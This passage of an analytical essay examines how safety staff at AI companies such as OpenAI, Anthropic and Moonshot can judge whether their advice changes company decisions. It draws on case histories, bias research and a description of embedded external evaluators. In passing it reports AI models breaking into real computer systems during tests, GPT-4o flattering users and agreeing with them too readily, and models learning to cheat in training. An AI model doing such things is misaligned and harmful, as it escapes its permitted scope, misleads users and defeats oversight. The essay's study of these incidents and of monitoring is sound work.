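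Conditions have improved somewhat since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025 on safety, fairness, privacy and other topics. It found that companies had become more aware of responsible AI work and had made it more professional and routine, but that staff still often lacked the training and organisational support to do it well.

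Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so most of what researchers know about the influence of such staff is what the staff believe about it. A frustrated employee may not notice that they changed a decision, and a contented one may take credit for a decision that would have been the same without them. More interviews would not correct these errors unless researchers could also see how the decisions were made.

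Safety staff at frontier AI companies are in several ways better placed than the people in these studies. More than half of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed worked on responsible AI by themselves, and 11 of the 26 volunteered to do it on top of their official jobs. Frontier AI companies employ whole safety teams, and a researcher who finds a danger listed in the company's safety framework can point to a promise the company has already made.

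But that is still less power than people asked for at a workshop Rakova and colleagues held at a machine-learning conference. Several groups there recommended that people at many levels, from individual employees to outside board members, should be able to veto an AI system, and that nobody should be able to overrule a decision to stop. Safety staff at Anthropic can only advise on such decisions, so they are guaranteed a hearing, but their advice may not change the outcome.

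A company's decision to use a new model internally matters because the model can do harm, or speed up the building of its successor, before any customer sees it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that far less is known about how companies make these decisions than about how they decide on public releases, and that some researchers suspect companies largely lack formal procedures for internal use. Safety staff may be the only people who can see whether their advice affects these decisions. But without a formal procedure, there may be no point at which anyone asks for their advice.

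### Influence on defaults and drafts

The argument so far is unfair to companies in one respect, because a company that takes safety seriously would also grant easy requests first. A sensible manager fixes a simple problem the same day and takes longer over a request that would delay a product by three months. Staff who drop their weaker requests may be judging well what is worth the company's time. Small successes can also lead to larger ones. In several of the organisations that Rakova and colleagues studied, volunteers investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use, and their results led the organisations to set up full-time teams.

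Counting concessions also misses some of the most valuable influence. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed said their advice worked best when product teams came to them while still deciding what to build. A safety researcher who suggests a better design in the first week causes no delay or argument, and by launch the product team may think the design was its own idea.

Defaults, which apply unless someone changes them, can have a large effect for the same reason. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) describes a tactic called piggybacking, in which staff add ethics questions to a review the company already requires, such as its privacy review. Every product team then has to answer the questions, and nobody has to win the argument again for each product. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies that went further and required an impact assessment at the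 start of every project. A committee had to approve any use that the assessment showed was sensitive.

Busy executives at AI companies often edit drafts lightly, so whoever writes the first draft decides many details that nobody later discusses. The person who first drafted Anthropic's new threshold for chemical and biological weapons may have had more effect on risk than a colleague who won a month's delay for one model.

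People who take safety jobs at these companies point out that an outside researcher has to hope someone at the company reads their paper and acts on it. Inside, it is a manager's job to make the case for the team's work to the people who build the model. This makes it easier to have influence but harder for the researcher to see it, because the manager does the persuading in meetings the researcher doesn't attend.

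Companies can also avoid harm by not launching a product. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely talk about the products they decided against, so outsiders hear about the failures of ethics staff far more often than their successes. Staff may not hear about the successes either, because a product manager who expects the safety team to object may drop an idea before mentioning it to anyone.

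These are good reasons not to treat a lack of visible victories as proof of failure, but much weaker reasons to believe that any particular employee has influence. An employee with no influence would see the same lack of victories and could find the same reasons reassuring.

Staff can partly check whether their advice had any influence. A researcher who keeps the draft they commented on can compare it with the final version to see which of their suggestions appear there. This is better evidence than a thank-you email, although someone else may have suggested the same changes. The researcher can also look for a case where the new wording made a team do something it didn't want to do. If there is no such case after a year, the wording may have made no difference, or teams may have adjusted their plans to fit it before anyone had to enforce it.

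A default can also be easy to follow when a company adopts it and become harder to follow later. Anthropic's original commitment to pause required little of it in 2023, when its models were far from the dangers the commitment was meant for. Whoever wrote it could reasonably have thought it would bind the company. By February 2026 those dangers were much closer, and Anthropic dropped the commitment. The commitment may still have done some good, since it gave staff a reason to prepare protections they might otherwise have put off. But for more than two years, nobody at the company could have told from the text alone whether Anthropic would keep it.

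## What companies have given up for safety

While its models were still weak, Anthropic gave up little by promising to pause. A decision that does sacrifice money, time or competitive position for safety is the strongest evidence of influence an employee is likely to get, because a company that ignored its safety staff would seldom make one.

When a company gives something up for safety, someone still has to work out why. The same five questions help: who wanted something, what did they want, what would the company have to give up, what did it do, and what would it probably have done anyway? Outsiders can usually find out what a company did, but they seldom learn who asked for it or what would have happened otherwise. Employees are better placed to find out both.

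### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, which may have been worth more than a billion dollars.

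OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work who said it never got close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. The team still published some research, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

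In a later New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on or closely with the team put its share of OpenAI's computing power at 1–2%. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

A group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*, 2024). OpenAI answered that it would, over several years. NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) also reprints a post in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the pledge covered "safety efforts across the entire company".

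The original announcement gives this answer some support, since OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the computing power specifically for aligning superintelligence, and described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. If all of that other work counts towards the 20%, the promise is much easier to keep.

The timing was vague too. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 300 a year later. Spreading the promised 20 units evenly over four years gives 5 units a year, which is 1.7% of 300. So the 1–2% the team reportedly received could fit the 5%-a-year reading of the pledge.

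The executives' reported behaviour fits that reading less well. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she had been following a slower schedule, she could have told him so.

OpenAI already had an alignment team in 2023 and would presumably have given it some chips anyway, so the pledge may have changed the research very little. The pledge did help the company keep its researchers, and Leike later called it a "pretty effective retention tool". The evidence that staff had influence comes mainly from what happened when they lost it. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough standing to win arguments over chips. Five of them said access got worse after he took part in the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, though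 another said the team had struggled from the beginning.

OpenAI gave up almost nothing by announcing the pledge. It would have had to give something up in the first quarterly budget after that, and a researcher who had joined because of the pledge could have checked then whether it did.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter people and agree with them too readily. The model encouraged some users' anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

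In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It launched the model because of the good user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

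OpenAI would have given up little by waiting, because it updated the model every few months and users would hardly have noticed if one update had arrived a few weeks late. An employee should therefore take this refusal more seriously than a refusal to delay a whole new model. However, the testers had only a vague sense that something was wrong, and it is unclear whether any of them asked OpenAI to hold the launch, so there may have been no request for managers to refuse.

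The withdrawal is weak evidence of the testers' influence, because users were complaining in public and OpenAI would very probably have acted without any earlier warning from staff. The testers did influence OpenAI's launch rules, since the company wrote that it would in future block a launch over concerns like theirs even when the user data looked good. But the new rule is only a promise until it stops a launch that managers want.

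### Two reversals at Anthropic

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes that commitment as a binary trigger. A board member preferred the more flexible replacement to being tied "to the mast".

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He also thought unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Around that time, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

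There is no public record of a pause under Anthropic's old commitment, so nobody can point to a particular model that the company would have held back. But safety staff can no longer argue for stopping a training run by trying to show that the company has reached its own trigger for a pause, as they could before February. They now have to persuade its leaders that stopping is a good idea, when those leaders may have strong reasons to disagree.

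Nine months later Anthropic delayed a training run, though no rule required it to. Kaplan had objected to binding promises, so he could still support a particular delay without contradicting himself. But the delay makes the argument about competitors look less decisive, since Anthropic evidently thought it could accept losing at least six weeks.

Anthropic's other reversal was over zero data retention, an arrangement with some business customers under which an AI company doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic decided to end the arrangement, then changed its mind. Zarkesh counts this as a case of giving up a safety policy because of competition, but does not report Anthropic's reasons.

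Safety staff might want the records because nobody can search conversations that the company has deleted. Anthropic found its fourth break-in by going back through old test transcripts. But a bank or a hospital would understandably object to having its records kept, and Anthropic might fear losing it to a competitor that kept nothing. Privacy is also worth protecting for its own sake, so the reversal may have been the right decision.

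An employee who had argued for keeping the data would have won at first. If they had recorded the result on the day of the decision and never checked again, they would still count it as a success.

### OpenAI's two-week pause

When a model called Astra approached the "Critical" level for hacking ability, OpenAI's framework still required the company to stop development at that level until it had worked out further protections (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI says it paused training for two weeks, the first time it had paused any of its AI development over safety.

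OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the post on 18 August. The company also began monitoring far more of its training and testing, which took extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work used. It wrote that its stricter security had come at "great cost" and had delayed its research.

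OpenAI paused when its main competitor, Anthropic, did not. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI therefore risked falling behind, which makes its pause better evidence of a sacrifice for safety than if every company had stopped together.

The cause of the pause is less clear. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July, but in its own post it named the break-in and Astra's abilities as the two developments behind its sense of urgency. The dates also suggest that the break-in was a cause. If the two-week pause was over by 18 August, it must have begun by about 4 August, before OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level. Staff may already have suspected what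 the tests would show, but the break-in probably did more than the framework to start the pause.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left OpenAI without a pause. This is plausible because several leading safety staff had recently left, but it is an outsider's inference. Freedman did not name anyone who had asked for the pause or threatened to resign over it.

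OpenAI also had another reason to go slowly. The US government was reviewing new models before release, so some of the delay may have happened even without the pause. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training under tighter controls, and the company released Astra sixteen days after announcing the pause.

One of those controls gives staff some power. If the new monitoring raises an alarm about a serious security breach, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity themselves. The people on those teams will soon know how often they have stopped a valuable training run and whether their managers supported them when they did. They would learn more about their influence from this than from the original pause.

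### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

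*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. It might delay the release further if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

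Anthropic's stated reason for delaying the training of its latest AI model was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). According to Amodei, no incident caused the delay. But Anthropic was under a good deal of outside pressure. Prominent safety researchers had left, and critics had published their statement that it was not a safe company. On the day it went public, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on self-improving AI.

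Some readers of the announcement wondered whether the delay was real. Three commenters on StanislavKrym's post discussed it, none of them with inside information. One asked if Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose such a trick. The third thought Anthropic had room to slow down because Chinese companies were falling behind, now that they found it harder to train their models on the outputs of American ones.

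Many employees could answer the first commenter's question. Someone who had seen the schedule in October would know whether the run was due to start in November, and someone who manages the company's chips would know whether they had been used for other training. The staff transfers are even easier to check, because people know who has joined their team and can see in six months who has gone back.

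It is hard to tell what the delay cost shareholders. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so employees with shares were richer on paper that morning. The delay may still have cost them money, because other news could have raised the share price. The essay announcing the delay also proposed new laws that investors may have liked, and rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption had been going round all weekend. But investors may also have thought that a safer Anthropic was a better business, in which case a company that cared only about profit might have made the same choice.

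Nothing public shows that staff caused the delay. Amodei wrote that "we" had decided on it but did not say who argued for it. Many employees of AI companies had signed an open letter that summer calling for tools to slow development, so their views were public. Suppose an employee thinks outside pressure alone gave a 40% chance of such a delay, and that influential staff would have raised this to 60%. By the formula used earlier, an employee who was 50% confident that staff have influence should now be only 60% confident. Someone who sat in the meetings could become much more confident, or much less.

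Anthropic has accepted less restraint for itself than it wants for the whole industry. Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, while Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days. That is still longer than any law requires, and a company has more to lose by waiting when its competitors don't have to.

### Moonshot's missing training data

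Before releasing its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

The previous Kimi model had scored 33%. Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57.5 percentage points, and Moonshot gave up 9.5 of them, or about a sixth. That was a real loss of ability, but the new model was still far better at hacking than the last one. Whether the removal lowered total risk depends on what people could have done with a model scoring 90.5% that they can't do with one scoring 81%, and we can't learn that from a single test score.

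The choice matters more for Moonshot than it would for OpenAI, because Moonshot published the model's weights in November. Anyone can run the model on their own machines, where Moonshot can't monitor them or block a request. Removing the material beforehand was one of the few protections that could still work after publication, although a determined user could add such material back through further training.

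The commercial cost was probably small. Some customers test their own defences by attacking them and would have liked the stronger version. But Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro led open-weight models on one independent index in early December.

Nobody has reported who at Moonshot wanted the change. A safety researcher may have proposed it and spent months persuading the company. The company may equally have worried about the Chinese authorities, or about foreign governments restricting its model after a summer of break-ins by AI agents. A Moonshot employee who knows the history could easily say which explanation is right, but outsiders can see only that the company gave something up.

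### When the record shows who was responsible

There is better evidence of staff influence from OpenAI's early years. Executives considered raising money by getting countries to compete to fund the company, so that refusing to pay would feel dangerous. They discussed the plan with at least one potential donor, according to the New Yorker passages that Mowshowitz quotes. Several employees then talked about quitting, and OpenAI dropped the plan. Page Hedley, who advised the company on policy and ethics, thought Altman always gave more weight to the prospect of losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers.

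Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says the plan was never serious, in which case OpenAI might have dropped it anyway. Still, unlike the others, this case has a known group of employees, a threat that would hurt the company if carried out, and a witness who connects the threat to the decision. The employees had power because OpenAI needed them, as the Tennessee Valley Authority needed the agricultural colleges, so they didn't have to convince anyone that the plan was wrong.

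Anthropic says its security team directed a company-wide effort in April 2026 to strengthen the company's defences. Where necessary, this took priority over other work, including research. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training, and product teams stopped building most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work.

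Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported these transfers alongside the pauses that followed Anthropic's July disclosure of break-ins by its models. By Anthropic's account the transfers came first, so the incidents can explain only the pauses. That makes it more convincing that the security team acted on its own initiative, but Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason to agree, because its weights are among its most valuable property. A company with no interest in catastrophic risk would want to protect them too.

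The same month, Anthropic stopped all changes to the tasks it used for reinforcement learning for roughly a month. Staff had found that the system for checking these tasks could no longer keep up. They flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty and put them back only after fixing them. This slowed the people who build models, but the better tasks also helped the product, since a model that learns to cheat in training is likely to cheat customers too. The staff deserve some credit for noticing the problem, but this example doesn't show what would happen if safety and the product conflicted.

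Amodei believes that safety often also helps a company recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes new recruits explaining which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then "become much more interested" in the practice. If this is right, better applicants partly make up for what a company gives up for safety, and applicants can influence companies they never join. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic.

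### Keeping a log

People who argue about a company's record tend to choose the decisions that support their case. In October, Calvin criticised Anthropic for decisions that included deals for $500 billion of computing power and a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules on internal use. Amodei answered with a list of choices that had cost the company business. According to Mowshowitz's summary, these included supporting California's law, delaying the Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China and giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

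Nobody can subtract one list from the other, and both leave out requests that the company refused in private. An employee can keep a better record by writing down each request before knowing how it will turn out. The entry below shows what a GPT-4o tester might have recorded, with an invented prediction.

| Request | Expected cost | Prediction | Outcome | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
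| Hold the April 2025 update until someone has studied the change in tone | A few weeks' delay to one update; managers set aside good user data | 30% chance that OpenAI waits if testers object, 10% if nobody does | OpenAI launched the update, began withdrawing it three days later, and promised to let such concerns block future launches | Users' public complaints would have led to the withdrawal anyway |

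An employee's safety request should name an action and a date, because no decision would count as ignoring a complaint like "the tone feels off." Before the decision, the employee should estimate what the company would give up by agreeing, in units that managers care about, such as weeks, staff, chips or sales. People who have just won an argument are likely to remember the other side giving up more than it did.

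It is more useful to estimate both the chance that the company will act if the employee asks and the chance that it will act anyway. The difference, here 20 percentage points, is the influence the employee expects to have. If the two numbers are the same, the employee expects the request to make no difference and might spend the time on something else.

The second probability is a guess about what would have happened without the employee, but they can check how good such guesses are by also logging and predicting decisions they leave alone. Suppose they record ten decisions they tried to influence and ten they didn't, and give each a 30% chance of going the safer way without their help. If three of the ten they left alone go the safer way, their guesses look about right. If six of the ten they tried to influence also do, luck is an unlikely explanation, since it would produce six or more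 only about 5% of the time. If six go the safer way in both groups, the employee has been underestimating the company, and their requests probably made little difference.

This works only if the two groups are alike, so the employee can't press only the easiest requests or always go to the same sympathetic manager. Decisions to give something up for safety are also rare. An employee may see one or two a year, which is too few for any calculation, and will have to rely on what they can learn about how each one came about.

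The employee needs to check the outcome again after six months or a year, because Anthropic's decision on data retention and OpenAI's promise of computing power would both have been logged as victories on the day they were made. A colleague who disagrees with the employee about the company is the best person to write the rival explanation. The log will describe unreleased models and private arguments, so the employee has to keep it where the company allows staff to store confidential notes.

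## Biased insiders, biased outsiders and what outside review can correct

An employee who keeps a careful log still has to interpret the entries, and may want one answer more than another. Motivated reasoning means judging evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. It differs from lying because the person comes to believe the conclusion. A safety researcher with a well-paid job and friends on the team has motives to conclude that the work helps, while someone who resigned in protest has motives to conclude that it backfires.

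### How taking a side changes what people believe

In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein review experiments that they and their colleagues based on a real lawsuit from Texas. An injured motorcyclist had sued a car driver for about $100,000. In each pair of participants, one played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both read the same case papers. They then tried to agree on a settlement, knowing that delay would cost them both money and that a judge's award would apply if they failed.

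Before bargaining, each participant privately guessed the judge's award and could earn a bonus for a close guess. The motorcyclists' guesses were still about $18,600 higher on average than the drivers', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. Among pairs who learned their roles only after reading the papers, the guesses differed by about $6,900, and only 6% failed to settle. Much of the bias therefore arose while people were reading, before they argued with anyone, and a safety researcher reading a test result likewise always knows which company they work for.

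Warning participants about the bias did not reduce it, and they tended to expect it in the other side. Asking participants to list the weaknesses in their own case did help. In that experiment, the gap fell from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. The experiment had only 49 pairs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large.

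In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman asked participants to act as auditors, whose job is to be impartial, and value a fictional company. Some were the seller's auditor and others a possible buyer's. Their public valuations favoured their clients. When the researchers then offered them money for an accurate private estimate, those estimates leaned the same way, so the participants seem to have believed what they had reported. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, describes a study in which professional auditors judged ambiguous accounts. They were about 30% more likely to approve the accounts when they imagined that the company itself had hired them.

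Nobody has run such an experiment on safety staff at an AI company. These staff have far more at stake than the participants did, which should make their bias worse, but they also have years to find their mistakes and colleagues who criticise their work.

### Money, friends and a good cause

Shares are the most obvious source of bias. An employee with $10 million of stock would lose $200,000 if a delay lowered the share price by 2%. The employee may not know in advance whether a delay will raise or lower the share price, since Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its delayed training run. But few people would be indifferent to a decision that could change their wealth by that much.

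Readers of Carlsmith's November 2025 essay about joining Anthropic disagreed about how much owning company shares biases employees. Carlsmith was going to help write the company's description of Claude's values and planned to accept shares, at least at first. One reader objected that someone in that role should not stand to lose a fortune by judging that a model was unsafe to train or release. An Anthropic employee replied that they hardly ever thought about their shares when arguing inside the company for something commercially costly. They suspected that much stronger biases came from their friends, a secure and prestigious job, the fear of saying something wrong and the pleasure of being in the know.

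Another reader doubted that anyone could know this about themselves, since people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted the point but remained confident. The experiments support the reader's doubt, because the auditors' private estimates were biased even when they were paid to be honest. They also give the employee some support, because being given a role was enough to bias participants who had neither shares in the company nor friends there.

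Wanting to do good can also bias people. Zarkesh, who criticized Anthropic's strategy after leaving the company, writes that people who see themselves as altruists find it extraordinarily uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. Zarkesh had been proud of the work and found the thought deeply unsettling. Anthropic's case for staying ahead also rests partly on distrust of its competitors, so an employee who comes to trust OpenAI more may have to lower their opinion of their own job.

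Zarkesh already had doubts while working there, but saw the full extent of the motivated reasoning only after leaving. The biases had been hard to notice because intelligent, well-meaning colleagues shared many of them. Over the next three months, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with employees of other AI companies, people in AI safety and journalists, and became more convinced of the reservations that had led to the resignation. This testimony is useful, but the people in those conversations were a new social circle with its own opinions.

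Secrecy between teams makes it easier to assume that somebody else has dealt with a problem. Anthropic's policy guarantees at least 200 of its about 5,300 employees access to the unredacted risk report. Many of the others may know little more about the company's riskiest systems than a well-informed outsider does, yet think they have an insider's knowledge.

The people who disagree may also have left. Suppose a team starts with 50 members who think the work helps and 50 who doubt it, and 10% of the believers and 30% of the doubters resign each year. After three years, about 36 believers and 17 doubters remain. The share of doubters has fallen from half to about a third, although nobody has changed their mind. If the company replaces those who left with people who already admire it, the share will be even lower. A poll of the team's opinions would therefore partly reflect who stayed.

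An error by Anthropic shows how insider bias could work in practice. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Mowshowitz notes that it later backed away from that explanation, and Anthropic has since put part of the blame on the models. The first explanation suited the company. It may also have been an honest guess from early evidence, but motivated reasoning would usually feel like an honest guess to the people doing it.

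### What outsiders can't see

Outsiders have less to lose if a company looks bad, but they also know less about it. For example, METR could freely publish the main conclusions of its November assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. An employee with access to that evidence can check whether the conclusions follow from it, while an outside critic has to guess or trust one of the two organizations.

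Critics also have reasons to want a particular answer. Some have a job scrutinising AI companies, an audience that expects criticism, or a long record of saying that safety work does harm. People who turned down a safety job, or left one and gave up unvested shares, would like to have been right. In the exchange with Calvin, Amodei pointed out that one can suggest an ulterior motive for any of Anthropic's costly decisions. That is true, and if critics treat every refusal as proof of greed and every sacrifice as publicity, no evidence could count against their theory. Insiders have the same problem if they count each granted request as influence and each refusal as a sign of how much the company needs them.

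It helps to give more weight to what people say against their own side. Carlsmith warned about extinction when about to join Anthropic, and Zarkesh praised the company's recent sacrifices after leaving it. Either could be wrong, but their situations would not lead us to expect these views. A former employee who still owns shares and criticises the company is likewise arguing against their financial interest, though the criticism is consistent with their decision to leave.

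### Checks an employee can arrange alone

The easiest remedy comes from the lawsuit experiments. An employee can write down the best reasons to think their work backfires before deciding whether it does. This takes an afternoon, and reading a warning about bias is no substitute.

A confidential adviser outside the company can go further, especially one who doesn't know which answer the employee wants. In the experiments, people judged more fairly when they read the papers before learning their role. An employee could copy this by giving a friend at a university two short accounts of a public decision, one by someone who thinks it made the world safer and one by someone who doesn't, without saying which is their own. The adviser still depends on what the employee chooses to include. The employee must leave out confidential information, including many of the facts that matter most, so the adviser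 is better at finding bad arguments than factual errors.

Employees who write down predictions before joining have a record of what they thought before the job could influence them. A person who joined Anthropic in 2024 could have written, "If the company drops its commitment to pause, I will take that as strong evidence that competition decides its policy." The company dropped the commitment in February 2026. By then, the employee might have learned how hard it is for one company to stop alone and come to think the prediction naive. That change of mind may reflect what they learned or the job's influence on their judgment. One way to tell is to ask whether the new argument would have convinced them before they joined, and then to try it on someone who still holds the old view.

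Carlsmith had published detailed views on AI risk before joining Anthropic and planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with the company. But Carlsmith declined to rule out moving closer to colleagues' opinions. This is reasonable, because an employee who treats every change of mind as corruption can't learn from the job. Under terms agreed in advance, Anthropic has to approve what Carlsmith writes about work done there, but not what Carlsmith writes about AI in general.

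Giving up shares removes the financial interest, but Carlsmith thought the sum too large to turn down casually, partly because it could go to charity and partly for ordinary reasons such as security and family. Carlsmith kept open the possibility of selling or giving up the shares later. If only the most scrupulous people refuse shares, safety jobs will pay them far less than jobs that make models more capable, and some good researchers will choose the better-paid work. Carlsmith also raised the option of paying safety staff the same total in cash, which a company could do immediately. Staff would still depend on their salaries and so have a reason not to annoy their managers, but their pay wouldn't fall if a launch slipped by a month.

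Readers also disagreed about how shares affect an employee's credibility. One thought that colleagues might listen more to a shareholder who argues for caution, because that person would lose money alongside them. The public would probably listen less to such a shareholder, since many people already suspect that AI companies talk about catastrophe to make their products sound powerful.

Promising shares to charity reduces an employee's bias less than it seems to. According to an employee in the same discussion, Anthropic matches gifts of up to half of an early employee's shares at three to one. Suppose such an employee has $10 million of stock and gives half, and that the match is also in stock. The charities then hold $20 million, and a 2% fall in the share price costs them $400,000 and the employee $100,000. The employee's reason for wanting the company to succeed is now less selfish and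 easier to feel good about, but it is, if anything, stronger than before.

### Evaluators who work inside

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee, in order to combine insiders' knowledge with an outsider's independence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the older practice of testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught problems like the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. The danger also depends partly on how well staff monitor a model inside the company and how they respond to alarms.

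Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic would admit such evaluators, and Altman soon promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it shows outsiders the evidence and lets them report what they conclude. The company also says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, but it doesn't apply that rule to its own staff, some of whom draft the risk reports.

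EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) sets out METR's terms at Anthropic. OpenAI named its assessors a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The first three are best known for testing and investigating AI models, while Goodfire specialises in interpretability. The four assessors' terms vary a good deal.

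| Evaluator | Access | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people in the offices, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic can't veto findings. It can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and decides what falls into them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved employees | Two reports. OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
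| METR at OpenAI | Model snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their unedited reasoning and selected alignment tests | One report. OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only internally |
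| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Some findings as the work goes on, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any request for more access. But Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted copy of its findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The directors may therefore learn about an internal model that the public never hears about.

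Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise. To Mowshowitz, Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four partners seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people OpenAI has not already approved.

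Giving reviewers more access doesn't always mean the public learns more. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their light review of Anthropic's risk report under older terms that gave Anthropic a veto, but Anthropic redacted nothing. METR saw much more for the November assessment, but most of its best evidence stayed secret. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

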